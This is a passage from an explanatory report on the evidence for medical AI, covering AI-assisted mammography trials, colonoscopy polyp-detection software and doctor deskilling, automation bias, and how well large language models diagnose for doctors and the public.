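In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI can't save a second reading as it can where double reading is standard. American radiologists in the CAD studies also recalled about 9% to 13% of women, whereas the early MASAI analysis found recall rates of about 2%. A program that adds information for a Swedish radiologist might have quite different effects when used by an American radiologist who already recalls five times as many women.

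Nor did MASAI measure deaths from breast cancer. Interval cancers are a better substitute than detection counts, but they remain a substitute.

### PRAIM: when radiologists choose

The largest study of newer AI in breast screening, known as PRAIM, took place in Germany and was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women who attended 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

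Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use Vara's program. The program tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%, which issued an alert and showed the suspicious area if a radiologist judged one of these normal. Radiologists therefore had to form their own opinion before seeing the alert. They changed their minds in 1,077 of 2,233 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in the AI group among mammograms that the program had tagged as normal.

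The researchers put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used Vara's software. But radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their work list before choosing which software to use. Some read the mammograms tagged normal with Vara's software and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software could enlarge all four images at once and made it easier to discuss difficult cases with colleagues. As a result, women with suspicious mammograms were more likely to end up in the control group.

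Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their planned analysis and use weights instead. They estimated the probability *e* that a given team of radiologists would use AI for a mammogram with a given tag. A mammogram read with AI had a weight of 1 − *e*, and one read without it had a weight of *e*. If a team used AI for 90 of 100 mammograms tagged normal, those 90 would have a total weight of 90 × 0.1 = 9 and the other ten a total weight of 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the two groups would count equally.

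| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Weighting more than doubled the apparent gain in cancers found, to 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The adjustment may well be correct, since several other methods gave similar results. A placebo analysis, which should have found no effect, gave a difference of 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so it could not rule out a moderate remaining bias. For example, a radiologist might have switched software after noticing something on a mammogram that the tag did not capture.

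About 60% of the extra cancers detected in PRAIM, which amounted to one per 1,000 women, were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The rate of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues say it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how the extra detections affect interval cancers.

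### What other countries are doing

ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they lack radiologists. Randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the United Kingdom.

British researchers have also tested Google's mammography system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the system had a sensitivity of 54.1% on 115,973 stored mammograms, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read them. (These figures are lower than MASAI's partly because the researchers followed women for 39 months and so counted more cancers found later as missed.) The researchers also ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, and had to reset its threshold because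 the new mammograms differed from the stored ones. A trial using the old threshold might have produced misleading results.

### Should diagnostic AI need a randomised trial?

CAD is the best argument for requiring trials. The software could mark cancers, and reader studies suggested that it helped radiologists find them, but neither fact showed what would happen in a clinic. CAD had been on the American market for 17 years by the time Lehman and colleagues published their results. A trial could have compared reading by one radiologist with and without CAD before Medicare began paying for it.

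Randomisation also avoids the problem in PRAIM, because nobody chooses which women get AI. Some studies instead use a paired design, in which radiologists read the same mammograms with and without AI, as the English CAD trial mostly did. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish paired study that Eisemann and colleagues summarise, found 4% more cancers with AI and one radiologist than with two radiologists. Paired studies need fewer women because they compare two readings of the same mammogram. However, if either reading leads to a recall, doctors treat any cancer they find, so nobody learns whether it would have become an interval cancer or remained harmless.

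The main argument against requiring trials is that software changes faster than researchers can test it. MASAI took nearly five years from the first woman's enrolment to the final report. PRAIM lasted 20 months, during which Vara updated its product ten times and the underlying AI models three times. Trials are also expensive, and if every company had to enrol 100,000 women to test each product, few products would reach patients. Delay also does harm if the software would have found dangerous cancers or relieved an overstretched service.

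Another objection is that accuracy studies are sometimes enough. If a new program finds the same disease as an existing test, and trials have already shown that treating that disease helps, there may be little need to repeat those trials. This argument is fairly convincing for severe diabetic retinopathy, where specialists agree that the patient needs treatment. It is much less convincing for breast screening, because the extra cancers that AI finds may differ from those in the earlier trials. A program that detects many more cases of DCIS changes who receives treatment, and an accuracy study cannot show whether those women benefit.

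So the case for a trial is strongest when a program finds new kinds of cases or changes how many people check each result. Véliz and colleagues were right that overtreatment is hard to detect without randomisation, but MASAI shows that even a randomised trial may not detect it quickly. Its two years of follow-up were enough to compare interval cancers, but not to establish how many of the extra 76 women needed treatment.

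Trials of screening AI can be faster and cheaper than drug trials. MASAI took place within Sweden's existing screening programme, where women attended their usual appointments. A health service that has already decided to adopt AI could introduce it first for randomly chosen women or clinics and use cancer registries to follow everyone. The German sites could have done this by using the software to randomly assign mammograms to be read with or without AI. At Sweden's rate of interval cancers, a randomised study the size of PRAIM would include about 760 such cancers. A ratio of 0.88 would then have a confidence interval of about 0.76 to 1.01, which would not quite establish a reduction but would be much more informative than MASAI's.

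## Colonoscopy: whether clinicians can vouch for the AI they use

Radiologists in the breast screening trials could overrule the software. Clinician expertise, the last of the five kinds of evidence, supports trust in a system only if doctors can tell when it is wrong. The most direct evidence on whether they keep that ability comes from colonoscopy.

A doctor performing a colonoscopy passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then inspects the lining while withdrawing the tube. Growths on the lining are called polyps. Some are adenomas, which can develop into cancer, so the doctor removes them. Polyp-detection software analyses the video as it arrives and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether the box contains one. The software cannot mark a polyp that the camera never shows, such as one behind a fold the doctor did not examine.

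The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR):

ADR = colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma / all colonoscopies

A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It doesn't measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many of the other patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. But patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Differentiation of Colon Polyps*, a 2019 review, rates vary from 7% to 53% between doctors, and screening colonoscopies may miss 20% to 30% of adenomas.

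### Trials, routine practice and guidelines

In pooled results from 41 randomised trials with about 32,000 participants, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.8% of patients when they used the software and 37.4% when they did not (The Hospitalist, 2025). Products may differ somewhat. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pools 48 trials, reports a relative increase in detection of 26% for ENDO-AID, 18% for CADEYE and 15% for GI Genius, but the margins of error overlap.

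Results in everyday practice have been weaker. Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024), in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, randomised patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, where experienced doctors had an ADR of 38.4% with the software and 37.7% without it. With only 497 patients, the margin of error was about eight or nine points either way, so the trial could not rule out a gain as large as the pooled one. But Patel and colleagues pooled the non-randomised studies and also found no benefit. In Taiwan, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomised 1,356 people at hospitals where doctors already had high detection rates, and showed only that the software was not inferior. Detection rose significantly in one exploratory subgroup, people with a positive stool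 test, but the extra adenomas were mostly tiny.

Tiny adenomas seldom become cancer, but finding them can lead to more frequent colonoscopies. Modelling suggests that using the software on 10,000 people would prevent 11 cancers and two deaths but add 635 surveillance colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. The modellers had to make many assumptions to estimate cancers from adenomas.

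Two guideline panels looked at this evidence in 2025 and reached different conclusions. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a guideline for The BMJ, weakly recommends against routine use. Its panel considered what an individual patient would want, and thought that extra procedures were likely and the benefits small and uncertain. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) makes no recommendation either way in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*. Its panel counts better detection as an important substitute outcome but rates the evidence on cancer itself as very low in certainty. Shahnaz Sultan led the AGA panel and is also an author of the BMJ guideline, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from one panel overlooking a trial. Larry Kim, the AGA's president-elect,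 told The Hospitalist that values decide the matter when the evidence of benefit is this uncertain.

### When a doctor's agreement counts as evidence

None of these trials tested whether doctors could catch the software's mistakes, yet the argument that clinician expertise supports reliability depends on their ability to do so. According to this argument, a doctor knows the disease and the patient and has information the software lacks, so she will notice many of its wrong outputs, and the outputs she accepts are more likely to be right than unchecked ones.

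The argument needs a condition: the doctor must be able to detect the system's errors independently. If she accepts whatever appears on the screen, her agreement adds nothing, just as a second X-ray classifier adds nothing if it always agrees with the first. For missed disease, the condition can be written as a product:

share of disease the pair misses = share the software misses × share of those cases the doctor also misses

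A doctor who accepts all of the software's correct detections can still find some of the cases it misses. If the software misses 10% of cases and she would find 70% of those unaided, together they miss 3%. If she stops looking once the software has found nothing, they miss the full 10%.

In colonoscopy, the software's false alarms are much easier to catch than its misses. When it draws a box around a harmless fold, the doctor can look at the fold and dismiss it. If she removes a polyp, a laboratory can examine the tissue. But when the software overlooks a polyp, no box appears, and she will find the polyp only if she is still searching the whole lining herself. She may therefore be much better placed to vouch for the boxes than for the areas the software leaves unmarked.

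### Radiologists with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested it by asking 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that guides what doctors do next. The system suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and then a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (Radiological Society of North America, 2023).

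| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the advice was correct, so a hospital that compared its radiologists only on such cases could not have told which of them would notice an error. Experience helped when the advice was wrong, but even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, chose the wrong category more than half the time.

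The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in some respects. A hospital probably wouldn't keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time, and a wrong BI-RADS category does not always mean a missed cancer. The percentages also compare different mammograms, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 misleading ones without any advice.

Yan Chen and colleagues made that comparison in a 2026 pilot study with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with the tool. For the 14 cancers in the set that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images when the readers used the tool.

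If a tool misses 10% of cancers, these figures imply that the pair would miss 6.1% (10% × 61%), compared with 2.9% if the readers searched as well as they did alone. The readers' check would still help, but much less than their unaided skill suggests.

False alarms did less harm. On the 14 normal mammograms that the tool marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The tool's low scores may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, where it scored its marks at only 10% and 35%, the number of readers who marked something suspicious fell from six to two. The study was small, and every reader worked unaided first, so some of the changes might reflect practice or a second look. Even so, the pattern fits the point about colonoscopy, that doctors can examine a mark but have nothing to examine when the software makes none.

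### The Polish colonoscopy study

The AI was present in those experiments. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened when doctors who regularly used AI worked without it. The study used records from four Polish centres that had introduced ENDO-AID between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. After its introduction, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

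The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the three months or so before AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

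| Centre | ADR without AI, before introduction | ADR without AI, after introduction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 / 197 = 29.4% | 33 / 157 = 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 / 198 = 21.7% | 23 / 110 = 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 / 199 = 39.7% | 53 / 192 = 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 / 201 = 22.9% | 36 / 189 = 19.0% | −3.8 |
| All | 226 / 795 = 28.4% | 145 / 648 = 22.4% | −6.0 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less far across the image when they had detection software, as one would expect if they were waiting for a box to appear.

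The study was observational, though, and something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. Adenomas are much more common in some patients than others (the doctors found them in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones), so a different mix of patients could easily shift the ADR. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

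The results on AI days give some support to this explanation. With the software on, the ADR was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved without it in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same product raised detection by about a fifth, which would have brought 28.4% up to about 34%. A change in patients would explain why detection was lower than expected on both kinds of day, but so could a loss of skill, if the doctors had become less thorough even with the software running. The Czech news article *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí* (Centrum.cz) reports Romańczyk as saying that the team could not tell whether doctors saw less without AI or carried out the examination differently.

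The fall was also uneven. Detection rates fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women among the 19 doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. If both groups had kept their original rates, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients, and the five women account for roughly two-thirds of that shortfall. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, so a local cause seems possible. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may explain why rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest. It explains the overall fall less well, since there is no sign that the researchers picked the centres for their high rates.

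It is also unclear how much the fall would matter to patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half in their number.

If the fall was real, it also affects how the randomised trials should be interpreted. In the Polish centres, AI would appear to have raised the ADR from 22.4% to 25.3% if only the second period were considered, although doctors had achieved 28.4% before they had AI. Randomising patients does not prevent this problem, because the same doctors treat both groups. Randomising doctors or whole clinics would prevent it, as long as those in the control group never used the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest only that the effect might account for part of the benefit in earlier trials. It would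 matter mainly in trials where doctors had used AI long enough to depend on it.

### Whether the loss lasts

Losing unaided skill may sometimes be acceptable. In a letter responding to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from skill reallocation, in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and attend to other things. For example, a doctor who relies on the software to spot polyps might put more effort into exposing the whole lining. They compare skill reallocation to the use of calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is unavailable or wrong.

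That is a reasonable view about patient care, provided the software performs well, but it is a problem for the claim that doctors can vouch for the software. A doctor who has handed over the search for polyps can no longer say much about which ones the software misses, so the evidence for its reliability has to come from validation instead. Doctors may therefore be able to vouch for a system when a hospital adopts it, but become less able to do so over the following years, even if the software doesn't change. Good software may speed this up, because doctors who rarely see an error get little practice in recognising one.

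According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, only the Polish study offers direct evidence of such a loss so far. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the best follow-up, and it is more reassuring. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The follow-up tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using GI Genius. It measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, which does not require laboratory results.

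| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The experienced doctors may still have had a modest lasting loss, since the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points. The less experienced doctors had well over a year to improve by the last phase, so normal learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

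The Norwegian and Polish results are compatible because the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the software is gone. If so, the loss would matter mainly in hospitals where the software is sometimes unavailable, and when doctors using it need to notice what it misses.

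Two other studies also found no loss. Okumura and colleagues reported that detection without AI did not decline over three years, though doctors may improve for other reasons over that time. An editorial on their work is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. In Poland, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better quality measures among doctors who had trained with AI, but it included only six doctors. In a letter published alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who learn to look for boxes may never develop a systematic search of their own. They recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off.

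### Testing the pair

Instead of relying on a doctor's approval of the software, researchers can measure how well the two perform together. Complementarity means that the pair makes fewer errors than either would alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it for a set of cases *D* with known answers. If *L* is the amount of error, the pair achieves complementarity when:

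*L*(pair, *D*) < min{*L*(human, *D*), *L*(AI, *D*)}

This is harder to achieve than it sounds. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *o* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrules. Then:

error rate of the pair = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*o*

A doctor working with an AI makes fewer errors than the AI alone only if the AI errors she corrects outnumber the correct outputs she overrules. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the doctor alone would be wrong in 150. Working with the AI, she corrects 40 of its 100 errors but overrules 50 of its 900 correct outputs. That leaves 60 of the AI's errors and adds 50 of her own, for a total of 110, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone. A more accurate AI gives her fewer errors to correct and more correct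 outputs to overrule by mistake.

Pooled evidence suggests that this usually happens. Ferrario and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies from many fields. Human-AI pairs often beat humans alone, but on average they did not beat the better of the two partners. On prediction and decision tasks, they did significantly worse than the better partner. They did better on creative tasks, such as producing images or text. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence did not reliably help, although Dratsch recommends showing confidence as a safeguard against automation bias. Because these are averages and some pairs did outperform both partners, a hospital would need to test its own doctors with its own system.

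Ferrario and colleagues propose treating a history of complementarity as a reliability indicator. They extend computational reliabilism from algorithms to doctor-AI pairs. On this view, a patient or regulator is justified in believing the pair's conclusion if the whole process, including how the doctor consults the AI, is reliable. Past complementarity is evidence of this because it suggests that the doctor and the AI have been correcting each other's mistakes. The evidence is stronger if the gain from pairing them is large and persists after software updates and changes in the patient population.

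Complementarity, in which a doctor and an AI make fewer errors together than either does alone, is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A doctor who always followed an error-free AI would be very reliable, but the pair could not outperform the AI. A pair that is wrong 35% of the time achieves complementarity if its members are wrong 40% and 45% of the time on their own, but nobody should trust it with a diagnosis. An overall gain can also hide worse results for some groups of patients. The measure doesn't help a doctor decide whether to overrule a particular output either, because it requires cases whose answers are already known.

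Complementarity also takes time and effort. In Yan Chen's experiment, readers spent a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none. Ferrario and colleagues therefore recommend "efficient complementarity", which takes into account the time, training and monitoring needed to achieve the gain.

The measure is difficult to apply to colonoscopy because the software cannot steer the camera and so has no error rate of its own. Researchers can only compare doctors' performance with and without it. The Polish results suggest another problem, which also applies to other uses of AI. If doctors lose skill, they can perform better with the software than without it, but no better than they once did alone. A fair test would therefore include their performance from before they started using the system.

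Hospitals can have this information if they record it from the beginning. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. Individual doctors would be hard to monitor this way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced and another 820 from after, but the 19 Polish doctors averaged 42 each before and 34 after.

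## Language models that diagnose

Polyp-detection software does one job on one kind of image, so a hospital can at least define a test for it. By contrast, a single large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can draft a letter, explain a blood result or suggest causes for a headache. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, then train it further to follow instructions. Many people already use these models for medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month.

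This flexibility makes all five kinds of evidence harder to obtain. Nobody can specify the right output for every question a person might type, so verification covers even less than it does for an X-ray classifier. Validation needs a defined group of patients and an intended use, but people ask chatbots about anything from a child's rash to chest pain. Robustness tests can try only a few of the many ways to word a question. A track record applies to only one version, and companies release new versions every few months. Clinician expertise is missing when the user is a patient at home.

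### Different answers to the same question

An LLM calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks from the likely ones partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of runs. Model A has a 90% chance of being right each time it runs on any case, and its runs are independent. Model B is right every time on 90% of cases and wrong every time on the rest. The probability that model A gets a case right three times in a row is 0.9³ ≈ 73%.

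| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One run is right | 90% | 90% |
| Three runs are all right | 73% | 90% |
| Some runs are right and others wrong | 27% | 0% |
| Most of the three runs are right | 97% | 90% |
| Three runs are all wrong | 0.1% | 10% |

Running each case once cannot distinguish these models, even though a doctor should use them differently. Asking model A three times and taking the majority answer removes most errors, and three matching answers are almost certainly right, but repeating the question doesn't help with model B.

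Errors across repeated runs are seldom independent, because every run uses the same network, with the same training gaps, and the same message. If the message omits a drug the patient takes, every run lacks that information. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave five models the same asthma emergency 25 times each and asked for a one-letter answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong every time, and two Claude models were right every time. GPT-5.2 was right four times, so only some of its errors came from chance.

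Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, sent the same messages to 15 models three times. The correlation between repeated urgency ratings was 0.971, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For estimating an average rating, *n* runs with correlation ρ are worth this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.971) ≈ 1.02

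Three runs therefore provided barely more evidence than one. The researchers used a low temperature of 0.2, and answers may vary more in consumer products.

Other tasks show more variation. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with exact quotations. On one of its measures, GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3 in the first round and 68.8 in the second, although the questions and settings were identical. Variation matters most when software acts on its own answers, such as by ordering tests in a patient's record. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) recommends that benchmarks for such systems repeat each case and check the order placed as well as the verdict.

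Changing the wording of a case can expose errors that repeating the same prompt misses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 one asthma case in 16 versions that differed in the patient's race and sex and in remarks unrelated to the symptoms. The model recommended emergency care in only seven. Bean and colleagues describe two people who sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

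### New versions

Weilnhammer and colleagues also compared older and newer models from four companies. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Older and newer model | Overall accuracy | Emergencies recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6 | −5.4 | +7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | +25.0 | −3.6 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 | −2.7 | 0.0 |
| Grok-3 and Grok-4 | +6.8 | +4.2 |

There were only 28 emergency cases, so a 3.6-point change represents a single case. Still, a hospital could not have assumed that a newer model would be better at this task.

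Old versions can also disappear before anyone finishes testing them. The researchers ran their main tests in March 2026. When they tried to repeat some failed runs in August, Grok-3 and Grok-4 were no longer available through the service they used. (Regulators have to decide when a changed product needs new evidence.)

### What benchmark scores measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers. Medical benchmarks mostly come in three kinds:

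- Exam questions. MedQA, a popular set, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, for which the usual pass mark is about 60%. The correct answer is always among the options, and the question already contains the facts needed to choose it.
- Published case reports. The model reads a description from a journal and names the disease. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a high score may not carry over to common complaints.
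- Simulated consultations. A second LLM plays the patient, and the model has to ask for information. This is closer to practice, but the simulated patient may give clearer and fuller answers than a frightened person would.

Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, can inflate all three kinds of score. MedQA has been public since 2021, and case reports are available online with their diagnoses. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test, but 40% of the questions were in its training data and it answered all of those correctly. Its accuracy on the others is (90 − 40) / 60 = 83%, so its error rate on new questions is 17%, rather than the 10% implied by its overall score.

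Researchers can write new cases, but once they publish them, later models may be trained on them. The team that tested ChatGPT Health released all its prompts and results, which allowed Fraile Navarro and colleagues to repeat the test but also made the cases available as training data. Keeping a test secret prevents this, but then outsiders cannot check its answers.

By 2026 the leading models were doing well on harder material than exams. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a preprint from April, compared ten models' diagnoses with those doctors had made on the ward. GPT-5.1 scored highest and the ward diagnoses lowest. However, the graders were three LLMs. They ranked the models very similarly and didn't favour their own diagnoses, but they may all favour complete, well-organised answers over a busy doctor's notes. Scores also varied a little when grading was repeated,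 and for some cases the same grader gave a 3 about half the time and a 4 the other half.

### Doctors with and without a model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of whether GPT-4 helped doctors to diagnose. The researchers randomly assigned 50 American doctors, 26 fully qualified and 24 in training, to use their normal resources either alone or with GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases. Experts who did not know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis.

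The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the confidence interval for the difference, −4 to 8 points, excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026), the doctors with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and the others took 565, a difference that could be due to chance.

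GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%. It scored an estimated 16 percentage points higher than doctors with normal resources, but the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors using GPT-4 may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

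The result may also reflect the task. The written cases already included the relevant findings from the fictional patients' interviews and examinations. GPT-4 did not have to notice that a patient looked unwell or decide what to ask next, so its score of 92% applies only to the part of diagnosis that comes after the relevant information has been gathered and selected.

Doctors gained more from GPT-4 in a trial of decisions about treatment and further care. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomised 92 doctors between November 2023 and April 2024, and those with GPT-4 scored higher on five written cases than those without it. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that doctors are still better than AI at managing treatment. Both can be true because a tool that is worse than doctors at a task can still remind them of something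 they forgot.

Some researchers suspect that the problem lies in how doctors and models work together. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial of a version of GPT-4 that researchers instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis, instead of leaving doctors to work out how to prompt it. All of these trials used models that companies have since replaced. Newer models may answer medical questions more accurately, but that alone would not make doctors better at using the answers.

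### Members of the public

Patients are less likely than doctors to notice a model's mistakes. Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one of ten medical situations, such as having a sudden severe headache. Each person had to say what might be wrong and choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each situation, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

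The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
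| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group. With 600 responses per group, the trial could easily have missed an improvement of four or five percentage points in the choice of action, but it would probably not have missed an improvement of 15.

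The conversations show that information was lost both when people described the symptoms and when they used the models' suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with over 90% when they received the whole scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important facts, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when the model mentioned the right condition, people often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which about a third were correct. People were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones, and one explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

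Bean and colleagues then checked whether ordinary benchmarks would have predicted these problems, using 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. For several scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the matching questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. Simulated patients were little better as predictors. They chose the right action 57.3% of the time, and in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients succeeded or all ten failed, whereas real people's results varied much more.

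The participants were not ill and received £2.25 each, so they may have taken less care than someone with real symptoms. Real patients would also be more anxious, which might make them better or worse at explaining themselves. Newer models might ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect such models to score higher on benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users would do better. Finding out would require another trial with real users.

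### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

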